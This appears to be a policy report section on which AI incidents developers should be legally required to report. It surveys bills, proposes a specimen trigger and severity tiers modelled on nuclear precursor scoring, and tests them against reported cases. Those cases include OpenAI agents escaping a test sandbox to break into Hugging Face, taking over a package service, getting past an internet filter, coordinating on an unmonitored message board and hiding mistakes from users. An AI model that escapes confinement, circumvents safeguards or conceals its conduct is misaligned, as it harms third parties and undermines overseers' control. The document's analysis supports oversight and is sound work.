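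The developer holds most of the information that would explain an agent's attack. Pustozerova and colleagues consulted 23 experts on what a report about a compromised agent should contain. Their list includes the agent's memory, its level of autonomy, the tools it used and its messages to other agents. They found no standard for reporting security incidents that involve agents. Hugging Face could recover thousands of commands from its own machines, but only OpenAI had the message board and the agents' written reasoning.

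Victims' reports can still be useful when combined. CISA's new form uses a standard vocabulary for describing attacks so that the agency can connect incidents that look unrelated. In July the agents reached accounts at several companies besides Hugging Face. If all those victims had reported quickly to one agency, its analysts might have recognised a single campaign and traced it to OpenAI, since Hugging Face had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. But every victim would have had to notice the intrusion, fall under the same law and report within days.

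Some precursors have no victim to report them. The OpenAI agent that questioned an outside chatbot on September 20 did not break into another company's systems, so no cybersecurity law required a report from anyone outside OpenAI. The same is probably true of the OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub.

### Hugging Face and the Australian portal

Hugging Face was an unusually capable victim. It had AI-based monitoring, staff who could reconstruct the attack and the money to hire outside specialists. Its investigators also knew enough about AI to switch models when one unexpectedly refused to help analyse the attack. ETV Bharat reports that this commercial model's safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, and that the company then used an open Chinese model on its own machines.

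The company published its notice on July 16, though no law is known to have required it to tell the public. OpenAI then needed Hugging Face's evidence to connect its agents to the attack, which depended on the two companies choosing to cooperate.

OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government health portal in June, but its operator learned of this only months later. The deadlines in cybersecurity laws generally start when the victim knows or has good reason to believe that something happened. Australia's federal privacy law also gives an organisation 30 days to assess a breach once it suspects one, and requires notice once there are reasonable grounds to believe that a breach of personal information is likely to cause serious harm. If the operator suspects nothing, these deadlines don't start, so a breach can go unreported for months without anyone breaking a reporting law.

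An operator that learns of an incident late will also write a worse report. It may have deleted the logs that held traces of the incident, and it must rely on whatever the developer is willing to share for the rest. Any duty the portal's operator had to notify others depends on which records the agents opened, and OpenAI may know more about that than the operator does.

The GDPR requires a contractor that processes data for another organisation to tell that organisation about a breach without undue delay, because the contractor is often the first to know. California's data-breach law has a comparable rule for companies that store data they do not own. OpenAI held no data for Hugging Face or the Australian portal under such a contract, so neither rule required it to warn them.

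## Choosing the events that must be reported

Under cybersecurity law, the victim of a break-in reports what happened to its own systems. A rule for AI developers needs to specify what a model must have done, or shown it can do, before the developer has to report. Legislators have tried four kinds of trigger: the harm an event caused, an increase in the risk of disaster, the model's conduct, and a capability the model has shown. Most bills combine them. The choice of trigger matters more than any deadline, because a company first decides whether an event meets the trigger, and if it decides the event doesn't, no deadline applies.

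### Harm done

Wording based on harm is the easiest to apply. A company can usually tell whether somebody died or a hospital lost power, and the regulator receives few reports, nearly all of them important. California's item on loss of control, for example, requires death or bodily injury. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has one such item, for "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".

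The weakness of a harm trigger is that harm depends partly on luck, such as whether an agent reaches a hospital's server or a software company's. Arnold and Llerena add that a law limited to mass casualties or massive damage gives the government little information that it and the public would not already have. A harm trigger is still worth keeping as a backstop, because a model could hurt people without doing anything its developer had forbidden, but it cannot be the main way to catch precursors to catastrophe.

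### Increase in risk

California's legislature tried a different wording two years before the Hugging Face break-in. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, required developers to report any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm occurring" by one of these means:

- a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user";
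- theft, escape or unauthorised access involving the model's weights;
- "critical failure of technical or administrative controls";
- unauthorised use of the model to cause or help cause a critical harm.

A critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, caused in certain ways, or something comparably grave. An incident could be reportable even if the harm never occurred. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. The earlier version of New York's RAISE Act used much the same test, requiring an incident to demonstrate an increased risk of critical harm. New York dropped that test when it amended the act in March 2026 to match California's current definition.

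This wording covers dangerous events that the law's drafters did not foresee, and it leaves out mishaps that could never have led to disaster. But the company has to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and it benefits from a low estimate. The wording also leaves unclear whether an incident must make disaster more likely, as a theft of weights does, or may just reveal that disaster was already more likely than people thought, as a failed escape attempt does.

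Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, reportedly maintains that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in, and much of its definition fits. The first item applies because nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. The third fits because the sandbox, OpenAI's main safeguard, failed. The definition doesn't exempt evaluations, and it doesn't require deception or injury. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, but OpenAI describes its research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and a frontier model of that size very likely cost more.

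It is unclear whether the incident "demonstrably" increased the risk of catastrophe. While the agents were inside Hugging Face, they had administrator-level control and dozens of keys to other companies' services. They could do much more damage from there than from the sandbox, so the risk did increase for a few days. But OpenAI could argue that agents trying to pass a test were never likely to cause mass casualties or $500 million in damage. "Demonstrably" also requires evidence, and nobody has measured the risk.

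Wiener's claim is reasonable but overstated. Under SB 1047, California's attorney general would have had a good argument that OpenAI had to file a report, and a much better one than under SB 53. OpenAI would still have had a respectable counterargument.

A reporting trigger based on risk is more precise if it specifies what stopped the event from getting worse. One clause of the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, does this for near misses. It covers an incident that was reasonably likely to occur and would have posed a serious risk, but "was prevented only because of circumstances unrelated to the safeguards" of the developer, such as a third party's actions or luck.

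In the apartment fire described at the start, the neighbour who happened to be awake is a circumstance of this kind. In July, Hugging Face's staff shut the agents out after OpenAI's own safeguards had failed. The clause still leaves the company to decide whether something worse was "reasonably likely", and OpenAI could dispute that for the same reasons as before. But what stopped the incident is a better question than how likely a catastrophe was, because it concerns something that already happened and engineers can often answer it from logs.

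### Conduct

A conduct trigger lists things a model must not do and requires a report when the model does one of them. Moran's bill has the longest list. It covers behaviour that shows a model attempting to evade human oversight, deceive its evaluators or operators, circumvent safeguards, resist being shut down or modified, or "obtain unauthorized access to tools, systems, or privileges". An attempt is enough, so a developer would have to report an agent that tried and failed to break into another company's systems.

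The FRONTIER Act is much shorter. Its definition of a critical safety incident closely follows California's but drops the injury requirement from two items. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights therefore counts even without an injury, as does "loss of control of such model". Another bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 4656, lists "unauthorized autonomous action" among the behaviours that call for notice to a federal department.

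Conduct is usually the easiest thing for a developer to establish quickly. OpenAI could tell from its logs within days that agents had used stolen credentials, whereas METR and OpenAI needed weeks to work out why. A trigger based on conduct also requires a report whether or not the victim was lucky enough to escape harm.

The main objection to basing the trigger on an agent's conduct is that it would produce too many reports. Agents often exceed their limits, as California's count of more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI suggests, and most of those events probably did no harm. A list of reportable conduct also covers only what its drafters thought of. And if the test is whether an agent broke its developer's rules, a developer can reduce its duty to report by setting fewer rules.

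The FRONTIER Act does not define "loss of control." On a broad reading, the term covers any agent that leaves its sandbox. A company could prefer a narrower reading, in which control is lost only when the developer can no longer stop the model. OpenAI stopped its test on July 19 once responders understood the alert, so on that reading it might say that it never lost control.

The broad reading has some support from the sponsors. In a statement that Rep. Jay Obernolte's office published with the bill, Representative Erin Houchin pointed to an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. But a sponsor's remark is a weak substitute for a definition. Arnold and Llerena think loss of control and deception should each be enough to require a report, but that neither should be necessary, because both are hard to define precisely.

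Most of ExploitGym consists of getting into systems, so a broad exemption for tests would defeat a reporting trigger based on conduct. Moran's bill excludes behaviour "elicited solely through an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior", but only if the model is not in production deployment and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in deployment.

This is usefully narrower than California's exemption. OpenAI could say that its test was designed to elicit unauthorised access, because hacking was the task, but it could hardly say that the test was the sole cause of an attack on an uninvolved company. GPT-5.6 Sol was also already on sale, though the version under test had weaker safeguards. The last condition is the least useful, because a company would have to predict how a model will behave after release to know whether a report is due.

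### OpenAI's proposal for California

On August 21, OpenAI's global affairs team published a post asking California to amend SB 53. OpenAI wants frontier models to be monitored for "potential serious incidents" during training or evaluation. Its definition, as quoted by Engadget, covers behaviour that could get past an outside organisation's security "and compromise the third party's confidential information". OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models cannot get around a company's internal controls.

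The proposal requires monitoring, but the quoted text does not require reporting. If California adopted it without changing the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer would have to watch for a break-in like July's but could lawfully tell nobody about it. Legislators could easily fix this by requiring developers to report the same conduct they must monitor for, and OpenAI has not said that it would object.

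Monitoring is still useful because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. But OpenAI's tools raised alerts on June 27 and July 19, so a monitoring duty would also have to cover who reads the alerts and how they respond.

The wording describes an event clearly and suits the Hugging Face break-in, but it may fit that case too closely. Because of the word "and", the conduct must threaten confidential information as well as get past security. During the July attack, OpenAI's models used one outside account only to relay traffic and another to store data, and neither use obviously compromises confidential information. An agent that deleted a company's files without reading them might also fall outside the wording. So would an escape that reached no third party, and most of the warnings in May and June looked like that.

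The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's lobbying on the law, welcomed the specific request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. He was less impressed by OpenAI's account of its support for SB 53. On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive had asked for more, calling for a rule that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

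### Capability shown

A capability trigger requires a report when a model turns out to be able to do something dangerous, even if it has never done so outside a test. Three clauses of Moran's bill work this way. One covers capabilities that could "materially enable or accelerate offensive cyber operations" against important software or infrastructure. Another covers help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The third covers evidence that a model, unprompted, can substantially speed up or automate AI research.

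These clauses give the earliest warning. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, told the Gladewater Mirror that the government needs "a reliable window" into models that are developing dangerous capabilities. In August, OpenAI slowed work on an unreleased model called Astra because of the cyber risk it might pose. That was important news even without an escape, and a conduct trigger would not have covered it.

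A capability is hard to treat as an *incident*, though, because unlike a break-in, it doesn't happen on a particular day. It emerges gradually over months of training and shows up a little more clearly in each test. The bill's seven-day period begins when a company "knows, or reasonably believes" that a capability exists, and that day is hard to identify. It is also unclear whether a developer that has already reported that its model is very good at hacking must file a new report for the next, slightly better model.

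Requiring companies to report what their tests reveal would also give them a reason to test less, or to test in ways that make the model look weak. OpenAI switched off its safety filters in July precisely to avoid underestimating what its model could do. Capabilities are better reported in the regular risk summaries that SB 53 already requires, provided that the law sets minimum contents for them, so that incident reports can cover what models have done.

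### OpenAI's voluntary framework

On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, its own rules on which events it will disclose. Reuters had already connected OpenAI's agents to the hijacked German website. OpenAI staff had known about that episode and decided not to disclose it. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, the company said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

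The first reason shows how an event can fall between categories when a company has a procedure for security breaches but none for misbehaviour. The second reason treats novelty as a condition for disclosure, which keeps the number of reports down but leaves out repeated failures. Those are important because they show that the earlier fix did not work.

OpenAI's new framework covers "misalignment", which Gulf News's *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* summarises as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. This is the broadest description discussed here, and it does not require harm, a victim or a forecast. Any employee can flag a case, and The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that senior safety and alignment leaders decide what to investigate.

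OpenAI's framework sets the shortest timetable for the events that matter least to outsiders. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify somebody outside the company, have no fixed timetable. An event like the Hugging Face break-in would probably fall into this group.

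The six reports that came with it show what a very broad definition covers. In October 2025, a model that could not find a source for an answer uploaded a file to a hosting service and then tried to cite it. In April 2026, agents that were supposed to use only local files had trouble sharing them, so one agent put the files on the public internet and sent the others a link. In other cases, models hid mistakes from users or left instructions for later versions of themselves. Researchers can learn a lot from these reports, but few legislators would want to make reporting every such event a legal duty with penalties.

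The framework also lets the company decide whether to disclose an event. OpenAI calls the framework a first step and says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. Until those criteria exist, nobody outside the company can say that OpenAI has broken its own rules by keeping an event private.

### Five incidents against the wordings

The table applies each wording to five incidents at OpenAI. It assumes that the rule was in force at the time and covered the company and its models, so that only the description of the event is at issue. The incidents are:

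- the Hugging Face break-in in July;
- the takeover of OpenAI's package service, which OpenAI discovered on July 5;
- the German wiki, where agents wrote about 18,000 posts according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*;
- the training run of September 20, in which an agent got past an internet filter and questioned a chatbot;
- the agents' upload of local files in April.

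| Wording | Hugging Face | Package service | German wiki | Internet filter | File upload | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm: SB 53's loss-of-control item | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | "death or bodily injury" |
| Risk: SB 1047 | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Missed | Missed | "demonstrably increases the risk" |
| Conduct: OpenAI's proposal (monitoring only) | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | "third party's confidential information" |
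| Conduct: Moran's bill | Caught | Caught | Arguable | Caught | Arguable | "circumvent safeguards"; "unauthorized access" |
| Conduct: FRONTIER Act | Caught | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | "loss of control", undefined |
| Capability: Moran's cyber clause | Caught | Arguable | Missed | Missed | Missed | "offensive cyber operations" |
| OpenAI's voluntary framework | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Inconsistent with "instructions or safety constraints"; OpenAI decides what to publish |

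It is arguable whether SB 1047 covers the package service incident, because OpenAI's controls clearly failed but the damage stayed inside the company. The wiki case is arguable only because thousands of agents were coordinating where their developer was not looking, and agents used a similar message board to organise the July attack. Asking a chatbot questions does not cause a loss anywhere near $500 million.

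Moran's bill covers the September incident because the agent circumvented a safeguard, and the exclusion for evaluations cannot apply to a training run. Whether it covers the wiki posts is less certain. The agents circumvented a safeguard by posting there if OpenAI had tried to keep them apart or off outside websites, but not if they had permission to use the web and used it strangely. The file upload raises the same question, because an instruction to use only local files may or may not be a "safeguard".

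The break-in is strong evidence that the models could attack widely used infrastructure, which is the kind of ability the capability clause covers. But OpenAI might already have owed a report on that capability before July, since its tests are meant to measure it. Under this clause, the government would have learned about the danger but not about the escape.

The FRONTIER Act's row depends almost entirely on how the undefined term is read. Most of its arguable entries become "caught" on the broad reading and "missed" on the narrow one. The break-in is marked "caught" because agents moved through another company's systems for days without their developer's knowledge, which is hard to describe as control.

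The takeover of the package service matters most for early warning, because OpenAI discovered it six days before agents entered Hugging Face. Of the proposed legal wordings, only Moran's list of conduct clearly covers the takeover. OpenAI's proposal, made in response to the Hugging Face break-in, would not have required anyone to look for the earlier takeover.

### A specimen trigger

The specimen below is based mainly on a model's conduct, so a legislature would still need an item for people who steal a model's weights. The FRONTIER Act already has good wording for this.

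> A frontier developer must report any event in which its frontier model, alone or with other models, does anything listed in (a) to (c) without direction from the developer or a user:
>
> (a) gains access to a system, account or non-public information that belongs to someone other than the developer;
>
> (b) gets past a control that the developer relies on to confine the model, to keep it apart from other models, or to monitor it; or
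>
> (c) copies or tries to copy a frontier model's weights.
>
> (d) This duty applies during training, evaluation, internal use and public release, whether or not the developer plans to release the model and whether or not the event has caused harm.
>
> (e) A direction to carry out an attack in a test extends only to systems that the developer prepared for the test or whose owners agreed to it.
>
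> (f) Paragraphs (b) and (c) do not apply to conduct that a test was designed to provoke, if the conduct had no effect outside the environment built for that test.
>
> (g) An instruction to a model is not by itself a control.
>
> (h) The agency may by regulation add, narrow or remove kinds of event.

The opening words include "alone or with other models" because about 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack and many did only a small piece of it. The reference to users, an idea borrowed from SB 1047, excludes ordinary misuse, where the model does what a user directed, such as when a criminal tells a chatbot to break into a bank. Such misuse is serious, but it calls for different information and would bring in a very large number of cases.

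**(a) Other people's systems.** This clause keeps the strongest part of OpenAI's proposal but drops the condition joined to it by "and". Access alone is enough, even if the agent reads nothing confidential, so the clause covers accounts that agents used only to relay traffic. The developer cannot narrow the clause by loosening its own rules, because it cannot authorise access to somebody else's systems.

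**(b) The developer's own controls.** This clause covers escapes that have no victim yet. It would have applied to the package service, the internet filter and the message board that agents used in May. It refers to the control's purpose instead of using the term "loss of control", so a company can check the event against its own test plan without having to define control. The words "relies on" exclude trivial settings that nobody counted on for safety.

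**(c) Weights.** If a model copies itself or another frontier model outside its developer's control, the copy may be impossible to recall, so an attempt is enough to require a report. Moran's bill treats attempts similarly.

**(d) Stage of development.** The EU AI Act nearly did not cover the break-in because the research model that did most of the hacking was never meant for release. This clause rules out that reason for excluding an incident. It also states that harm is not required, so that nobody interprets the rule as requiring it.

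**(e) Directed attacks.** OpenAI prompted its agents to attempt advanced attacks, and a company in that position could say it had directed everything that followed. Under this clause, the company's direction covers only attacks on the test's targets. Companies can still run hacking tests without reporting each success, and can test a customer's systems with permission.

**(f) Staged tests.** Like California's exemption, this one covers tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It stops applying once the effects leave the test environment, which can be established without guessing how the model would behave after release. In Anthropic's April test of Mythos, the breakout the researcher had asked for would not have been reportable, but the model's further step onto the open internet would have been.

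**(g) Instructions.** This is the most debatable clause. Models constantly fail to follow instructions, and without this limit the specimen would cover much of what OpenAI now publishes voluntarily, including the April file upload. The drawback is that a developer relying only on instructions would have fewer controls for a model to get past, and so fewer events to report under (b). Clause (a) still applies to that developer, but a legislature worried about this should also require a minimum set of technical controls.

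**(h) Changes.** California's emergency office cannot change its definition. Arnold and Llerena argue that some power to make rules is necessary because events stop being informative once people understand them well. Moran's bill lets the Secretary of Commerce add new kinds of event. The specimen also lets the agency remove kinds of event, which should make the clause easier for companies to accept.

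Of the five incidents, the specimen covers the Hugging Face break-in under (a) and (b), and the package service and the internet filter under (b). It leaves out the file upload unless the agents also had to get past a technical barrier. Whether it covers the wiki incident is arguable, for the same reason as under Moran's bill, and only OpenAI knows what restrictions those agents were under. The specimen would also have covered the agents' use of Hugging Face users' tokens on May 26, if OpenAI had noticed it then.

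A trigger this broad would make many of the 80-odd losses of control that California attributes to OpenAI reportable. It specifies the kind of event but not how serious the event must be, so a legislature that adopted it without a way to sort minor events from major ones would create a lot of paperwork.

### Who could enact it

None of the federal bills had become law by early December 2026. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

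| Bill | Progress | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on June 25 | No later action has come to light |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced July 23; went to the Energy and Commerce and the Science committees | One sponsor is rewriting it |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Introduced in the Senate before the November elections | No later action has come to light |

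The dates for the first two come from LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the third with fellow Democrats Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. PYMNTS does not quote the bill's definition of a reportable event, so the comparison above omits it. The bill is easy to confuse with an earlier Warner bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), whose stated purpose is to improve how security and safety incidents are tracked and processed.

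The FRONTIER Act has attracted the most attention. In September, Representative Jay Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Since then, Democrats have won both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the bill's co-author, Representative Lori Trahan, is reworking it and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would expand incident reporting.

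As introduced, the act would displace the state laws. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing any rule that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers about reporting incidents. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that the clause is aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, although the word "new" could be read to spare laws already in force.

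The federal definition probably covers the Hugging Face break-in, while the three state definitions it would replace probably do not, so the change would favour disclosure in that case. But the ban on state rules is wider than the federal duty that replaces them. For example, it covers state requirements to report any "material failure of a safety mitigation", which is not on the act's own list of critical safety incidents. If a future event fell outside the federal definition, no state could require developers to report it. The ban would also override the specimen trigger entirely in any state that enacted it.

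Politico reports that Trahan's revised version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. That would leave room for a broader state trigger. However, if a state law covered more events than the federal act but allowed more time to report them, a court would have to decide which law was stricter.

California could act sooner than Congress. OpenAI requested changes in the last days of the legislative session, when it was unclear whether they could pass in time. No amendment appears to have followed. The Next Web notes that OpenAI has not said whether it will monitor its models during training if the law stays as it is.

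## Setting the severity threshold and handling the volume of reports

California's emergency office defended its position on the Hugging Face break-in by telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". AI companies lose laptops and receive phishing emails like any other business, and a state office that had to read a report on each incident would have little time for other work.

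The specimen trigger already excludes those cases because it applies only when a model acts without direction. It does not specify how serious an event must be before a developer has to report it, or how long the report should be.

### Too many reports or too few

If the threshold is too low, officials may miss the important reports among the trivial ones. Sidhu and colleagues describe a version of this problem inside AI companies, where automated monitors raise so many alerts that checking them takes a lot of staff time. OpenAI's responders let the hacking test continue on June 27 even though they had seen the agents' message board and had the logs. An official with a two-paragraph summary and several hundred others to read would probably do no better.

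Penalties could make the volume of reports even harder to handle. If a company can be fined for staying silent but not for reporting too much, its lawyers will tell it to report everything, in language so cautious that each report reveals little. This is a prediction based on incentives, and AI reporting laws are too new to test it. Reporting also takes time away from safety work, because the engineers who can explain an escape are often the ones who need to fix it.

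If the threshold is too high, the regulator will receive almost no reports. California's figures for catastrophic casualties and damage are at least clear, but Gomez and colleagues point to the large gap below them. A breach that affected 10,000 people and caused documented psychological harm would reach neither figure.

They also object that California's law considers each incident by itself. OpenAI's agents misused the same package service in May, June and July. Each episode could pass for a minor fault, but together they showed that agents kept getting out through the same place. Gomez and colleagues contrast this with the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires banks and other financial firms to assess related computer incidents together if they have the same root cause.

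DORA's numerical thresholds are also much lower than California's. An incident can meet one by affecting more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, lasting more than 24 hours, reaching two or more EU countries, or costing more than €100,000. A company can check these figures quickly, but they suit a bank outage better than an escaped agent. The agents at Hugging Face opened only five customer datasets, so a count of affected customers would make the break-in look trivial.

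### How nuclear regulators score a precursor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has ranked precursors by danger for more than four decades. In 1978 a committee that reviewed the commission's main study of reactor risk recommended analysing precursors as they occurred. The commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program after a reactor at Three Mile Island suffered core damage the next year. The method in NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) has four basic steps.

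1. **Screen the reports.** Power plants must report certain kinds of events to the commission. A national laboratory checks each report against a list of warning signs, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system. About 85% of reports go no further.
2. **Take the event as given.** An analyst opens a computer model of that particular plant, which contains the known chains of failures that could damage the reactor core. The analyst sets the frequency of whatever started the trouble to 1.0 because, in NRC's words, "the event happened". Equipment that failed on the day also fails in the model.
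3. **Calculate what could have followed.** Equipment that worked on the day gets a realistic chance of failing. The result is the conditional probability of core damage, which is the chance that the core would have been damaged given what had already gone wrong.
4. **Compare the result with fixed cut-offs.** The cut-offs are the same for every plant, with one exception for reactor shutdowns.

The score is the probability of core damage given the event and the failures that occurred. If equipment is out of service for weeks but no emergency happens, the analyst instead calculates how much the missing equipment raised the probability of core damage over that period.

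The imaginary plant with four independent safeguards, each of which fails in one emergency out of ten, shows how the scoring works. An emergency's score is the chance that the safeguards that held would have failed too. If one safeguard fails, the chance that the other three would also have failed is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, so the score is one in a thousand. If three fail, only one is left, and the score is one in ten. The second emergency scores a hundred times higher, even though neither hurts anybody.

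An event with a score of at least one in a million (10^-6) is a precursor. A score of at least one in 10,000 (10^-4) makes it an "important" precursor, and at least one in 1,000 (10^-3) a "significant" one, which the commission reports to Congress. The NRC web page *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* gives the same three figures and lists the colours that inspectors use for safety problems: green below one in a million, white from one in a million, yellow from one in 100,000 and red from one in 10,000.

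The exception keeps routine shutdowns off the list. When a reactor shuts down unexpectedly, the event counts as a precursor only if it scores above both one in a million and a benchmark for that plant, based on a standard kind of cooling failure. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in March 2024 scored six in a million, so it did not count because Waterford's benchmark was 18 in a million.

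On August 10, 2020, a windstorm with gusts above 100 miles an hour damaged all six outside power sources at the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down automatically, and two diesel generators powered its safety equipment until operators restored outside power about 25 hours later. Storm debris clogged a strainer and reduced the flow of water to one generator, so operators routed the water around the strainer. Inspectors found no violations that were more than minor.

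Even so, NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) put the conditional probability of core damage at 8 × 10^-4, or one in 1,250. On the most likely path to damage, both generators and two systems that pump water into the reactor fail, and operators cannot restore power within 30 minutes. The event came close to the cut-off for a significant precursor because the storm had removed so much of the plant's protection, even though none of this happened and the plant's staff had done little wrong.

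US nuclear plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, according to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Screening removed 141 of them, and nine of the remaining 24 were precursors. Inspectors found a tenth precursor that the plant had not reported. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (June 2026) has more recent counts.

The commission identified 74 precursors over the decade to 2024, and two of them, including Duane Arnold, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. It could identify those two as the worst only by scoring the others as well, which weakens the argument for a high threshold on the grounds that so few events contained most of the danger. The smaller precursors also revealed a possible problem with diesel generators, the type of equipment that had protected Duane Arnold. Sixteen precursors in three years involved failed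 generators, equal to the highest number on record, although the trend over the decade was not statistically significant.

The division of work between plant and commission is as useful to an AI regulator as the arithmetic. A nuclear plant reports that a listed kind of event took place, and the commission decides how dangerous it was. The plant then has 30 days to comment on the commission's analysis. California's deception item instead leaves the judgement about danger to the developer.

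### Why nobody can score an AI agent this way

The commission can calculate a score because its models cover one well-defined disaster, core damage, and engineers know the main chains of failure that lead to it. They also have decades of records on how often pumps, valves and generators break down.

For AI agents, there is no agreement on which disaster's probability to calculate or which steps lead to that disaster. Developers replace their models so often that a failure rate measured on one may be a poor guide to the next. Unlike pumps, agents also respond to obstacles. OpenAI rebuilt its package service after the takeover in early July, and agents found new flaws in it within days. When the same agent tries one barrier after another, the barriers do not fail independently, so analysts cannot simply multiply their failure rates.

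OpenAI could still have estimated the chance that its agents would go on from Hugging Face to cause mass casualties, but the answer would have come almost entirely from its own assumptions. Even reactor scores depend on assumptions. The Duane Arnold score would have been about ten times higher, and the storm a significant precursor, if the analysts had given the plant no credit for its portable emergency equipment. They had little data on how reliable that equipment was, so they assumed it failed three times as often as permanent equipment. But they could at least publish this assumption and test its effect in a detailed model of the plant.

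AI regulators can still ask the commission's basic question of how much protection was left after everything that had gone wrong. They can answer it roughly with ordinal tests, which rank events by seriousness without measuring how far apart they are. The six tests below are a suggestion, and nobody has yet tried them on a large set of incidents.

| Test | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary crossed | A control inside the test environment | The edge of the test environment | The edge of another organisation's systems |
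| Third party affected | Nobody | An agent used or read something without permission | An agent took, changed or exposed private data, or disrupted a service |
| Persistence | One attempt | Repeated attempts over some hours | Activity over days, or again after the developer tried to stop it |
| Concealment | None found | Use of a channel the developer was not watching | False or deleted records |
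| Number of agents | One | Several, acting separately | Several, working together |
| What stopped it | An automatic safeguard | The developer's staff | An outsider, luck or nothing |

The last test comes closest to the nuclear method. If an automatic safeguard stops an agent, at least one layer of protection worked. If an employee notices the agent and shuts it down, the automatic layers have failed but the developer still has control. If the victim stops it, as Hugging Face did, all of the developer's protections have failed.

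A developer can answer all six from its logs without deciding why the model acted. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria, partly because officials can rarely establish it when they first sort incidents. For the same reason, the concealment test depends only on whether an agent falsified a record.

The developer won't know some answers at first, especially on concealment. It should enter "unknown" for these and update the entry later, because a reader could mistake a blank for "low".

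### Three tiers of reporting

Gomez and colleagues propose a framework for testing each incident against eight criteria in order, with three possible outcomes: "escalate", "alert" or "discard". They designed it to decide whether an incident needs an international response, so a national regulator would have to adapt it. The first two criteria are whether AI was a cause and whether the incident is in scope. Under the third, a few kinds of event are escalated immediately, even if no one has been harmed: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights, and loss of the developer's control. Later criteria are used to group related incidents and to assess how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders and whether it can be reversed. The last criterion covers near misses.

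In a test on ten incidents, the framework escalated five, raised an alert for two and discarded three. One alert concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where security researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes and obtained 1.5 million access tokens. A middle tier is for incidents like this one, which did little harm but could have done a great deal if a criminal had gained the same access.

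Two changes would make the scheme work for escaped agents. First, the six tests should determine which tier each loss of control belongs in. If every loss of control went to the top tier automatically, all 80-odd of OpenAI's incidents would be there. Second, the regulator should keep a record of even the smallest events so that it can group related incidents later. A periodic count would provide that record with very little work.

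| Tier | Which events | What the developer sends |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate report | A "high" for third party affected; or a model copied weights to a place outside the developer's control; or a "high" on any three tests | A first account straight away and a full report later |
| Short report | Any other event with a "high" on one or two tests; or the model got out of its test environment; or it tried to copy weights | The date, a plain description, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and the six test results |
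| Periodic count | Everything else that meets the trigger | The number of events of each kind, and how many agent runs the developer carried out |

The first four items in a short report are the ones California already requires. The tiers use rules instead of a total score because ordinal ratings cannot be meaningfully added. A points system would count a "high" for the number of agents the same as a "high" for stolen data, even though they are not equally severe.

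The Hugging Face break-in rates "high" on all six tests. The earlier takeover of OpenAI's package service would also have required an immediate report, even though it harmed nobody outside the company. It lasted more than a week, agents coordinated through a message board, and it ended only when the overloaded service failed.

The agents' use of Hugging Face users' tokens in May would have needed a short report if OpenAI had noticed it. The September 20 incident, in which an agent got past an internet filter, would also have needed one. If an agent gets around a file restriction inside its sandbox but a second control stops it, the incident would appear only in the periodic count. The German wiki needs at least a short report because thousands of agents used it for weeks. Whether it needs an immediate report depends on facts such as what finally stopped them.

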